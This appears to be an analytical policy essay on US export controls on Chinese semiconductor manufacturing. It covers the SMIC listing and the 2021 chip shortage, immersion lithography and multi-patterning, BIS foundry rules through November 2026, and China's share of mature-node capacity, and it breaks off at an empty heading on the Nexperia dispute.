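SMIC's output does not seem to have suffered much. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in February 2021 that customers were not leaving and could not switch quickly because foundries everywhere were short of capacity (The Star's *Chinese chip foundry SMIC sees no exodus of customers* (2021)). Zhao had reason to reassure investors, but sales support his claim: SMIC's revenue in the first quarter of 2022 was 67% higher than a year earlier, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Export Controls Are Quietly Frustrating China's Ambitions*. Higher prices probably account for part of that growth, but a foundry losing many customers could hardly have grown so fast.

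SMIC also kept getting American tools. People familiar with the matter said the listing had failed to keep important technology from the company (IET's *US seeks to close loophole allowing SMIC access to American chipmaking tech*). Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, found that officials had approved licences worth more than $100 billion for sales to Huawei and SMIC (Tom's Hardware's *US China tech export approval rate proof of policy failure*). Suppliers don't always ship everything they are licensed to sell, but case-by-case review evidently let a great deal through.

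There is better evidence of hoarding. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, noticed that customers were receiving more chips than they were selling inside products, and concluded that someone was accumulating them. Verdict reports that Chinese companies had begun to stockpile in 2020 because they feared a US blacklisting like Huawei's. TechSpot's *TSMC chairman claims some companies are sitting on chip stockpiles* reports that Huawei had at one point built up a two-year stock of American chips, and that China imported a record $35.9 billion of chips in March 2021. That import figure is a poor measure of hoarding, because prices were rising and Chinese factories needed more chips to meet the world's demand for electronics. Many customers were also over-ordering simply because they feared running out, which DigiTimes gives as one reason China's three leading foundries each grew by more than 15%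 in 2020.

The SMIC listing can't have started a habit that already existed. The earlier restrictions on Huawei are a likelier cause, and in January 2021 analysts named them as one of many small causes of the shortage, along with the pandemic (Caixin Global's *Pandemic Demand, Smartphone Shuffle Put Squeeze on Global Chipmakers* (2021)). US controls therefore probably made the shortage somewhat worse, mostly through the restrictions on Huawei.

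### The dispute over SMIC's machines

In December 2021, when stocks of many older chips were down to a few days' supply, US officials were arguing about a gap in the SMIC listing. A machine that can make both 28 nm and 10 nm chips is not "uniquely required" for the smaller ones, so BIS did not presume that it would deny a license to export it. One proposal would have changed the words to "capable for use" to cover such machines. Leonard and King (2021) report in *Shares of China's largest chipmaker sink to lowest close* that the Defense Department and the National Security Council wanted the United States to make the change alone. The Commerce Department wanted other countries to join first, because companies such as Tokyo Electron in Japan could otherwise take the sales.

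In the remarks that Leonard and King quote, Raimondo said controls would not be effective if China could get the same equipment from an ally, and should not be so broad that they deprived companies of money for research. She did not mention the shortage in those remarks, even though her department was weeks away from publishing its survey. McCaul, who had been pushing for the change for about a year, said it had "nothing to do with the current chips shortages", presumably in response to people who thought it did.

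Some financial analysts thought so. In a report from that month, quoted by the columnist David Goldman, Citigroup warned that new restrictions might worsen the shortage and called them unlikely until supply returned to normal. BIS did wait until October 2022, when the shortage was easing. But when an interviewer asked Estevez about the date, he said that "the timing just worked out." He explained that BIS had been working on a very complex rule for some time and issued it once it was ready (CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022)).

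Officials had also just turned down a chance to ease the shortage. Intel had proposed making silicon wafers at a factory in Chengdu, China, where production could have started by the end of 2022, but the Biden administration strongly discouraged the plan because of security concerns, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. Officials were willing to give up extra supply for security, though cutting off chips that manufacturers already relied on would have been a harder decision. They may also have preferred Intel to expand in the United States, where it was asking for federal money.

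### A factory-by-factory approach

The best evidence that the shortage mattered comes from a Reuters report of July 2022, which Silicon UK's *US Mulls Fresh Restrictions On China's SMIC* summarises. Five people familiar with the matter said the Commerce Department was considering a ban on sending chipmaking tools to Chinese fabs that made chips at 14 nm or smaller. The ban would exempt the same companies' older fabs, to protect supplies of ordinary chips "as the world recovers from a chip shortage".

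Other articles, including Tech Wire Asia's *As China cracks Western monopoly on CPU chips*, repeated this explanation, but they relied on the same report. Nobody outside Reuters can tell whether the explanation came from all five people, one of them or the reporters. The department did not confirm it, saying only that officials weighed several factors in licensing decisions, including the node. Even so, the sources were well informed, because BIS adopted much the same policy three months later.

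Concern about the shortage would help explain why BIS distinguished between fabs. It could have cut off every fab that SMIC owned, as the Senate version of the MATCH Act would. Instead it closed the "uniquely required" gap for advanced fabs and let the same machines go to older fabs. But this also let American toolmakers keep many of their Chinese customers, so the design alone does not show whether the shortage or the toolmakers' sales mattered more to BIS.

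The shortage does not explain well why the limit was set at 16/14 nm. In the Commerce Department's survey, the hardest chips to find were made at nodes of 40 nm and above. Officials who cared only about those chips could have restricted 28 nm production as well.

### The temporary licence

In a section of the October 2022 rule on limiting short-term harm to supply chains, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the controls might disrupt some companies' business involving China. It offered an optional model certificate to help companies work out whether a product fell under the rule, and the temporary general licence for foreign companies that assembled, tested or distributed restricted chips in China.

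The licence ran from 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023. It did not allow sales to customers in China or override the Entity List. BIS asked companies how much they depended on China for this work and what they had done to depend on it less, so it seems to have seen the licence partly as a way to give them time to move the work elsewhere.

This is evidence that BIS worried about disruption, but it has little bearing on older chips. The licence covered AI processors and similar products, not the chips carmakers were short of. The rule did not restrict older chips, so BIS did not need to write an exception for them.

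BIS did not mention a shortage among its reasons for the node limits, but this is not strong evidence that the shortage played no part. Regulators seldom explain why they leave something unrestricted. BIS also relied on the rule's military and foreign policy purpose to skip the usual public consultation, so it had little to gain from adding economic reasons.

A year later, BIS made allowances even for some advanced production. In October 2023 it updated the standing permissions that let the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix bring restricted tools into their fabs in China. Thea Kendler, then assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, said this was critical to keeping the global chip supply chain viable (Kendler (2024), in *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific*). Officials evidently cared about the supply of chips well beyond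 the kinds that had run short, at least when the fabs belonged to companies from allied countries.

### Estevez on airbags

Estevez came closest to direct testimony about the shortage at the CNAS event on 27 October 2022, three weeks after the rule came out. A questioner suggested that the rule might hurt China's economy more than its armed forces. Estevez replied that it covered only a subset of chips, and that he had no problem with China making chips for airbags. He said "GM should not be having to park cars" for lack of an airbag chip, and that "we need that in the globe".

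He clearly had the shortage in mind and thought the world needed China's older chips. But he was describing a benefit of a rule BIS had already written, and he did not say BIS would have restricted those chips if they had been plentiful. At the same event he called BIS's actions "purely about national security" and said the bureau did not balance security against trade. The airbag remark does not fit that message very well, which makes it some evidence that the shortage shaped the policy.

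Estevez explained his reasoning more fully in June 2026. Before any major control, he said, officials went through a checklist: what they wanted to achieve, whether the control was likely to achieve it, whether they could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether they needed allies and how the adversary might retaliate (The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*). A chip shortage could count as an effect on industry, but he did not mention one.

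### Kendler in Tokyo

In early 2024 Kendler told reporters at the US embassy in Tokyo that there was "no interest in expanding" the controls to older chips. Kendler said officials had tried to keep the controls "as narrow as possible" and address only the threat to national security. The department had recently surveyed more than 100 companies about their use of older chips, and Kendler said it did so "to make sure that we have supply chain resilience".

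The idea that fear of shortages was behind the decision came from the press. In *US won't restrict exports of 'mature chips' to China*, Connatser took the remark about resilience to imply that restrictions could cause a shortage of simple but important chips. Evertiq, in *US government*, drew on the same interview in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei but wrote that the department was trying to balance national security against export revenue. Both articles mention American reliance on Chinese chips. Kendler's quoted words are consistent with either interpretation.

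"Resilience" could also mean nearly the opposite of what Connatser inferred. Export controls limit what China can buy, while the survey was about what American companies buy from China. Officials who ask about those purchases may want to protect them or to reduce them. The administration's next step suggests that it wanted to reduce them. *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that remarks by Raimondo in 2023 led to the survey, and that the administration then announced in May 2024 that it would double the tariff on Chinese chips.

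The date of Kendler's statement is more informative than the word "resilience". By early 2024 the acute shortage was over, and the department had begun to worry that China would flood the market with cheap chips. If the shortage had been the main reason for sparing older chips, officials should then have become more willing to restrict them. The memory of idle car factories may still have made them cautious, but they had other reasons to spare older chips that did not depend on a shortage.

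### The comparison with Russia

The United States has not spared older chips everywhere. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 38 partners imposed what Kendler called "essentially a blanket denial" of the tools and technologies Russia needs to sustain its weapons. Kendler told Congress that many older items, even recycled ones, could be used in Russian weapons and in the drones Iran made for Russia. In 2023 the United States and its partners published a list of 45 customs categories of electronics and other goods that Russia and Iran were seeking for missiles and drones.

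US officials therefore knew that older chips had military value, and were prepared to restrict them even though they expected some to get through. Kendler called the task of keeping such goods out of the war "formidable and constant". For China, by contrast, she described a "scalpel approach" limited to key, sensitive technologies (Kendler (2023), in *Remarks of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*).

Supply is one possible reason Russia was treated more strictly than China. China was a major chip supplier, while Russia made almost none of the world's chips, so the embargo on Russia could not cause a shortage elsewhere. But Russia was also at war, dozens of governments were willing to act together against it, and Western chip companies had far less to lose there than in China. Any of these could explain the difference, so the comparison cannot show that fear of a shortage protected China.

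Estevez offered some support for war as the explanation. In October 2022 he said he would expect the United States to take further action if something started happening "in the Straits", apparently meaning a crisis over Taiwan. Washington might then restrict older chips despite the risk to supply.

### Allies, rivals and revenue

Officials were more explicit about enforcement than about the shortage. At the CNAS event, Estevez made the same point about widely available tools that Miller later made. Kendler compared controls that other producing countries did not share to "damming half the river". Kendler also noted that the law had required BIS for more than fifty years to consider whether foreign suppliers could provide the same item, so the principle is much older than the shortage.

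BIS also took foreign availability into account. Estevez said the eleven or so kinds of tool it restricted in October 2022 had no foreign competitors at the time. Even then, one official conceded that the controls would become less effective if other countries did not join (Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules*). The number of foreign suppliers is reason enough not to restrict the many tools that only older fabs need.

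Allies had their own reasons to refuse wider controls. US officials were lobbying them before the rule came out, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Biden to hit China with broader curbs*. In July 2024 Estevez said some were still hesitating, partly because they feared Chinese retaliation and thought the United States could absorb more of it, and he added that they were "probably right" (Export Compliance Daily's *US Allies Hesitant to Control Chips Because of Chinese Retaliation* (2024)).

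American toolmakers also wanted restraint. In late 2024 they warned that tougher measures would catastrophically harm their business, and the administration prepared a package that stopped short of some earlier proposals (Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024)). It is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved, because officials had also spent months negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands. But Raimondo's 2021 remarks and the 2024 lobbying show that concern about revenue existed at the height of the shortage and continued after it ended.

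China could keep buying immersion DUV machines probably because of Dutch reluctance to restrict them and ASML's revenue from them, both of which would have existed without a shortage. A lack of military value or a large number of suppliers can't explain it. Officials who wanted to spare older chips could also defend the sales if they were sure the machines were going to fabs that made only 28 nm chips.

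## Can older and advanced chipmaking be separated?

Officials could seldom be sure of separating older chipmaking from advanced chipmaking, because an immersion machine that prints 28 nm chips can also print 7 nm ones. A policy that spares older chips has to distinguish them from advanced chips by the machine, by the fab that uses it, by the company that owns the fab, or by the finished chip. The distinction is hardest to make by machine because of optics.

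### What an immersion machine can print

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. A lens shrinks the pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Light spreads out as it passes through narrow gaps, so lines that are too close together blur into one. For a single exposure, the limit is:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The process factor, k₁, depends on the mask, the lighting and the coating. Engineers can lower it with effort, but not below 0.25.

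Immersion DUV machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, but a film of water between the lens and the wafer allows 1.35. With a process factor of 0.28, the smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = 40 nm, so lines can repeat every 80 nm. The tightest wires in TSMC's 28 nm chips repeat about every 90 nm, so one exposure can print them. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and even with a smaller aperture of 0.33, the same formula gives a half-pitch of about 11 nm.

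The wires of a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart and its fins about 30 nm, so a fab without EUV needs multi-patterning. One method is to print and etch every second line, then do the same for the lines between them. In another, the printed lines are temporary supports. The fab coats them with a thin film, strips the film from the top and removes the supports, leaving a thin wall on each side of where a support stood. Each printed line produces two walls, and a second round produces four.

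| Method on an immersion machine | Smallest distance from line to line | Example of what it can print |
|---|---|---|
| One exposure | 80 nm | Wires of a 28 nm chip (about 90 nm) |
| Doubled pattern | 40 nm | Wires of a 7 nm chip (about 40 nm) |
| Quadrupled pattern | 20 nm | Fins of a 7 nm chip (about 30 nm) |

A fab that moves from 28 nm to 7 nm can use the same lithography machines, which are the hardest part to replace. It also needs better tools for etching, deposition and measurement, and engineers who know how to combine them.

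### What multi-patterning costs

Extra exposures take up machine time. A machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour can finish a layer on all 275 if the layer needs one exposure, but on only about 92 if it needs three. The fab also has to etch, clean and measure the wafers more often, so each one spends longer in production.

Alignment is harder too. If the gaps should be 20 nm and a machine places the second set of lines 2 nm off, some gaps shrink to 18 nm and others widen to 22 nm, an error of 10%. In a 28 nm chip with gaps of 45 nm, the same mistake is an error of less than 5%. The method with temporary supports avoids much of this problem because the film forms at the same thickness on both sides of each support. But the fab still has to use further exposures to cut the long lines into separate wires, and a misplaced cut can break the wrong wire.

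Every added step can also ruin chips. If 30 extra steps each spoil 1% of them, 74% survive (0.99³⁰), and if each step spoils 2%, only 55% do. The yield is the share of chips that work. A wafer with room for 100 chips produces 80 good ones at an 80% yield and 40 at a 40% yield, so halving the yield doubles the wafers needed per good chip. If a layer also takes three exposures instead of one, each good chip uses six times as much lithography time for that layer.

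Large chips are more likely to be defective because they have more area for a defect to hit. If 80% of 1 cm² chips are free of defects, only about 26% of 6 cm² chips will be (0.8⁶). AI processors are often that large, although designers can include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones.

A commercial foundry facing these costs would buy EUV machines. SMIC cannot buy them, but it has state backing and its customers have few alternatives, so it can keep making chips that another company would consider too expensive to produce.

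### SMIC's 7 nm chips

In late August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC had made the phone's main processor with a 7 nm process. A year earlier, TechInsights had found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine, but that chip was small and simple. The phone was the first public proof that SMIC could make a complex 7 nm processor for a mass-market product.

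Raimondo was visiting China when the phone went on sale. She told Congress in September that the United States had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. SMIC's later output suggests she was partly right about quantity, but the phone had already shown that the company could make them.

In December 2025 TechInsights found that a chip in another Huawei phone was made with a denser SMIC process than before. The process was still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and TechInsights expected trouble with yields because the wires were so close together. In principle, a quadrupled pattern could print the wires of TSMC's 5 nm chips, which are about 28 nm apart. Analysts who doubt that SMIC can shrink its chips much further cite alignment and yield, which get worse each time a fab divides the pattern again.

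Huawei's AI processor for 2026, the Ascend 950, gives an idea of what China can do without EUV. Huawei announced a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 8,000 on the scale BIS uses for processors (1,000 × 8). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's H200 at 15,832 and its newer B300 at 54,000. The Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of the H200 and 15% of the B300's, but it is still well above the 4,800 at which BIS began restricting sales to China in 2022. SMIC probably makes the Ascend 950, and if so, it uses a type of machine that other Chinese fabs buy to make 28 nm chips.

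### Judging the machine

One way to separate the uses is by the machine's specifications. BIS (2023) sorted immersion machines by resolution and by overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another. Overlay is a sensible criterion because multi-patterning depends heavily on it. The strictest controls cover machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less. Machines with an error between 1.5 and 2.4 nm face American controls mainly when they are going to advanced fabs.

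Even the resolution test depends on the process factor chosen. BIS uses 0.25 in the formula above, which gives an immersion machine a resolution of 36 nm, within the 45 nm limit. With the value of 0.35 in the older international control list, the same machine would have a resolution of 50 nm and fall outside the limit.

ASML's NXT:1980i has an overlay error of about 1.6 nm, which puts it outside the strictest category by about 0.1 nm. That difference may lower a fab's yield slightly, but the machine can still make advanced chips. Engineers can also improve a machine's accuracy after the sale with new parts and better calibration. At a site that makes both kinds of chip, the same machine can expose wafers for a car chip in the morning and for an AI processor in the afternoon, so the specification does not help separate the two kinds of production once the machine has arrived.

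A stricter limit would cover more of the machines that can make 7 nm chips, but it would also stop sales to fabs that make only 28 nm chips. The MATCH Act covers all immersion machines despite this drawback.

### Judging the fab

BIS therefore also looks at what each fab makes. It generally treats a building as one fab, so a company can have an advanced fab that faces strict controls and an older one nearby that does not. This works if the two are separate, but wafers are easy to move. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out a bridge between two SMIC buildings, only one of which was under the strictest controls. Wafers could cross it without leaving the clean environment they need, so a machine in the less restricted building could do some of the work for advanced chips next door.

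BIS responded by making this kind of connection a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before shipping. According to BIS slides, exporters must treat the two buildings as a single facility unless BIS issues an advisory opinion that resolves the concern. This formally closes the gap, but it also extends the restrictions to any older chips made in the second building.

Older and advanced chipmaking are also hard to separate at TSMC's fab in Nanjing, which makes chips for cars, 5G equipment and consumer electronics at 28, 16 and 12 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't revokes TSMC's authorization to ship tools to its fabs* (2025). Only the 28 nm chips count as older. For years TSMC had a standing permission to bring in American tools. BIS ended it on 31 December 2025, after which suppliers would need individual licences for restricted tools, spare parts and chemicals.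 TSMC then obtained a licence for 2026, which allowed the fab to keep operating. If BIS had refused, the 28 nm lines could have suffered along with the 16 nm ones, even though US policy is to leave older chips alone.

A mixed fab is also hard to check. American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a site in China, and a visit shows only what the fab is doing that day. If the owner converts a 28 nm line to 7 nm a year later, BIS can restrict spare parts and service, but it can't take the machines back.

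### Judging the company

Listing companies means regulators don't need to inspect each fab. In December 2024 BIS created Footnote 5, a stricter category of the Entity List for organisations involved in advanced chipmaking. It put 16 organisations in this category, nine of them new to the list, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

The rules for chipmaking tools now have two tiers. BIS restricts some tools for all of China, wherever they were made. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the new rules apply to almost all other controlled tools made abroad only when a sale involves the organisations in the stricter category. This lets older fabs keep buying most of their equipment, as long as BIS has identified the right companies.

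A company like SMIC makes both older and advanced chips. If BIS restricts the whole company, it cuts off SMIC's older fabs too. If it lists only the subsidiaries that run advanced fabs, the other subsidiaries can order machines and perhaps share them with the listed ones. BIS tried to compromise with an exception for less advanced fabs. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the exception as allowing limited exports under strict conditions. Applying it still depends on knowing what each fab really makes. New companies, such as the substitutes that the House Select Committee on the CCP described, are another weakness because BIS can't list them until it finds out about them.

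Each test still makes evasion slower and more expensive. Together they make it harder for SMIC to build an advanced fab openly, although a machine sold for making older chips could also be used to make advanced ones.

### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

A foundry can tell older and advanced chips apart much more easily than a government can. It has the design files and runs the process, so it knows the node, the size of each die and roughly how many transistors it contains. But it may not know who will end up with the chips.

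TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when new American restrictions took effect. Four years later, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC alerted the authorities. It had already stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the Bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, after noticing that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

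US officials later told researchers that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two dies, so this was enough for about a million processors. TSMC may therefore have made the dies for a large share of the Chinese-designed AI processors in Zakaria's estimate. This means that counting China's lithography machines is not enough to estimate its supply of AI chips.

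TSMC knew it was making 7 nm chips for Sophgo. It could lawfully do this for many Chinese customers if the chips were not powerful enough to need a licence, so Sophgo only had to hide the real customer and what the chip was for.

### The January 2025 rule

BIS responded with a rule in the last days of the Biden administration. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes it as one of two rules designed to work together to close off China's access to advanced computing. The rule presumed that logic chips at 16/14 nm or below were controlled data-centre processors, so foundries needed a reason to clear a chip rather than a reason to suspect it, as before.

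The presumption covers many harmless chips. The law firm WSGR quotes BIS as saying the three ways to overcome the presumption were meant to exclude a "substantial number of low-risk transactions".

The first way is for the foundry to rely on the designer's statement that the chip is below the performance limits. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), the foundry can do this if BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Approved designers are companies that BIS has checked and listed by name. Authorized designers are companies from Taiwan and a group of friendly countries that meet certain conditions but have not yet been approved.

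The other two ways depend on the number of transistors. The foundry could package the chip itself outside China and confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or a packaging company approved by BIS could do so. The count includes every die in the package, so a customer could not pass the test by splitting a large processor into smaller dies. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying each die's area by the transistor density of the process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 300 mm² die reaches the limit of 30 billion. A phone processor of 100 mm² has about 10 billion and passes, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion and fails.

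This test was reasonable for its purpose, because a designer can lie about what a chip is for but can't easily hide the size of the die from the company that makes it. The test also allowed Chinese companies to keep ordering advanced chips for phones and cars.

Several Chinese AI companies still used the foreign foundries Samsung and TSMC until the rules changed again in November 2026, according to Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026). The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* reports that a person with direct knowledge told Reuters some had access to TSMC's 7 nm process, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. Some of these companies' chips may have been small enough to be allowed under the earlier rules. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, by 이 (2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes a further concern that Chinese companies could use shell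 companies in third countries to get advanced chips through approved packaging firms.

The law was also somewhat unclear. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the other January rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which had set worldwide limits on AI chip exports. A foundry could have concluded that the licence requirement behind the presumption no longer applied either. BIS later clarified that some of the older controls still applied.

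### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mostly about Chinese companies that rent AI processors in foreign data centres, but its summary also announces a change for foundries and packaging companies. The change leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption if the designer comes from a place that needs a licence for AI chips. BIS says this will give the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip plants elsewhere.

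According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS has removed the two ways that relied on the packaged chip for some designers. The change affects those from China and other countries on several US control lists, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised themselves. Foundries must check both where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by ordering through an office in Germany.

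BIS also added a licence requirement for shipping chips classed as data-centre processors to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. A Chinese designer could not therefore avoid the requirement by having such chips shipped to Malaysia first.

The 16/14 nm presumption had existed for almost two years when some reports treated it as new. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, for example, says earlier controls covered only high-performance AI chips and that BIS had now expanded them to all chips from those nodes. The November change stopped foundries from clearing a Chinese designer's chip by showing that it was too small to be a powerful AI processor.

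Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor shows the effect of the new rule. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, launched the chip in 2025. TSMC makes it at 3 nm, and it has about 19 billion transistors, well below the old limit of 30 billion. Under the January 2025 rule, an approved packaging company could have confirmed the count and cleared the chip. Under the new rule, a low transistor count no longer clears a chip, and BIS had not approved any mainland Chinese designers when the rule took effect. TSMC would therefore need a licence to keep supplying Xiaomi, even though the chip is meant for phones rather than data centres.

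### Phones, televisions and cars

TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to two people quoted by The Straits Times. It is generally limiting Chinese designers to 28 and 40 nm chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC confirmed it would comply with the rule but did not comment on these details.

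The 16/14 nm generation is about ten years old and is used in phones, televisions and cars. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule affects smartphone processors, chips for self-driving cars and other consumer products. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) repeats these remarks and reports that TSMC also paused some shipments to designers outside China while it checked whether they complied.

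Most of the world's phone chips should be safe, since the list of approved designers includes Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek. Smaller companies face more risk. BIS (2026) extended an application deadline for authorised designers to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer must have applied for approval to remain authorised, and it loses authorised status 180 days after applying, as ArentFox Schiff explains. If BIS is slow to decide, a company with no ties to China could be unable to get its chips.

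BIS has given up some precision to make the rule harder to evade. A transistor count separates a phone chip from an AI processor much better than a node does, but the foundry must still deal with customers who may be using someone else as a front. Combining a node limit with a list of trusted designers makes deception harder but harms more innocent companies.

For older chips, however, the line is fairly clear. A planar 28 nm chip does not trigger the presumption, whoever designed it. TSMC has been more cautious than the node limit requires. It has steered customers to 28 and 40 nm, although planar 22 nm chips also fall outside the presumption, and it has ruled out fast memory and advanced packaging. The packaging restriction makes sense because a customer could join several older dies to fast memory and use them for AI.

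An ordinary 28 nm microcontroller needs neither, so Chinese companies can still order one from TSMC. The designer of a 16 nm car chip can apply for a licence, redesign the chip for 28 nm and accept that it will be slower or use more power, or take the order to SMIC. Caixin expects Chinese fabs to benefit from the rule. But SMIC makes its most advanced chips on the same scarce immersion machines that Huawei needs for AI processors. Every phone or car chip it takes over at 7 nm therefore leaves less capacity for AI, unless Beijing gives Huawei priority.

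## Would restricting older chips cause another shortage?

Whether restricting older chips would cause another shortage depends mostly on the kind of restriction. A ban on selling new chipmaking tools to China would probably tighten the supply of older chips over several years, while a ban on servicing the tools already there could take chips off the market within months. The harm to factories elsewhere would depend on how many Chinese chips they use, and many factories do not know how many they use.

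### What American companies use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to find out with a survey in January 2024, and published the results that December in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. It received answers from 97 companies that put chips into their products, in industries such as cars, medical devices and defence. Their products contained an estimated $111 billion of chips, more than a sixth of the world's chip sales in 2023. BIS also asked 22 chip suppliers how they used Chinese foundries.

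Chinese foundries had made about 2.8% of the chips in the 97 companies' products, but only 1.3% by value, because these foundries specialise in cheap chips. Still, products that accounted for 66% of the companies' revenue contained, or probably contained, at least one of these chips.

44% of the companies could not tell whether they used any Chinese-made chips, and only 17% could say they used none. A chip often has no visible mark of the foundry that made it, and the company that designed it may not disclose the foundry. Three large companies accounted for 80% of the Chinese chips that BIS counted, so the 2.8% figure depends heavily on how well those three know their suppliers. Still, companies that knew their supply chains well reported about the same share as companies that did not, so there is no obvious sign that the true share is far higher.

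The suppliers gave more worrying answers, saying that no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them. They already used a second foundry for another 41%. Price was their main reason for using Chinese foundries, though the median Chinese price was only 10% lower. Some suppliers said foundries elsewhere did not want the work because it paid too little.

### Forty-eight chips in a car

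The average car in the survey contained more than 1,700 chips. If 2.8% of them are Chinese, that makes about 48. If the suppliers' 31% holds for cars too, about 15 of the 48 have no other foundry that could make them. This estimate is rough because it applies chip suppliers' answers to a carmaker's parts.

One missing chip can hold up a whole car, as happened in 2021. Suppose the 48 Chinese chips are all different parts, and each has a 1% chance of running out in a given month. The chance that none runs out is 0.99⁴⁸, or 62%, so the factory has a 38% chance of missing at least one. Real cars often use the same part several times, which lowers the risk, but a government ban would stop many parts at once.

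So the low share by value understates the damage, because factories can't sell a car that is only 98.7% complete.

### China's share of the world's older chips

China's share of world capacity is far larger than its share of the chips in American products. The Federal Reserve (2025) and MITRE's *Legacy Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity* (2024) both used the industry association SEMI's database of fabs to count capacity for older chips by country. In 2023 Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* also separated foundries from companies such as Texas Instruments that mainly make their own designs. For chips close to 28 nm, The Indian Express' *AI boom accelerates China's chip industry growth as demand strains supply chain* gives a SEMI estimate, and Liang's *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* gives a forecast. The highest figure comes from an Economist article that Hindustan Times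 republished in December 2026.

| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Chips in surveyed companies' products, made by Chinese-owned foundries | 2.8% |
| Rhodium Group | Capacity of all fabs at 20–45 nm, 2023 | 27% |
| Federal Reserve | Capacity of all fabs at 28 nm and above, 2023 | 30% |
| Liang | Foundry capacity at 28 nm, forecast for 2027 | 31% |
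| The Indian Express | Capacity at 22–40 nm, 2026 | 37% |
| MITRE | Capacity for older chips | 39% |
| Rhodium Group | Foundry capacity at 20–45 nm, once planned fabs open | About 41% |
| Hindustan Times | The world's 28 nm chips | About two-thirds |

The 41% figure comes from subtracting Taiwan's expected 39% of foundry capacity at these nodes from the close to 80% that Rhodium Group expected China and Taiwan to reach together. China's share of foundry capacity is higher than its share of all fab capacity because much of the American, European and Japanese capacity belongs to companies that make their own chips. A designer without a fab cannot easily hire that capacity, so the foundry share is the better measure of the designer's risk. The share of all fab capacity is more relevant to a carmaker that buys finished chips from Texas Instruments.

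BIS found that 66% of sales came from products that probably contained a chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. The share rose to 84% when it included foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of TSMC and Samsung. A US ban aimed at Chinese companies would spare those fabs, but a war or a Chinese export ban might not.

Hsiao (2026) points out in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries sell mostly to Chinese customers. This is a simpler explanation for the gap between 2.8% and 30% or more, because many of their chips go into Chinese phones, appliances and cars, which the 97 companies do not make. The survey is therefore more relevant to the risk to American factories, while capacity is more relevant to the risk to the world supply of electronics.

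The two-thirds figure is hard to believe, because The Economist names no source for it and no other estimate comes close. The difference between capacity and output can explain only a little of the gap. If China has 37% of capacity and uses all of it while everyone else uses 80% of theirs, it makes 42% of the chips (37 out of 87.4). Rhodium Group put China and Taiwan together at around 60% of capacity at 20–45 nm, so a combined share may have been mistakenly attributed to China alone, but that is a guess. A share of 30% to 40% is a safer assumption, and it is large enough to cause serious trouble.

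### The Nexperia dispute

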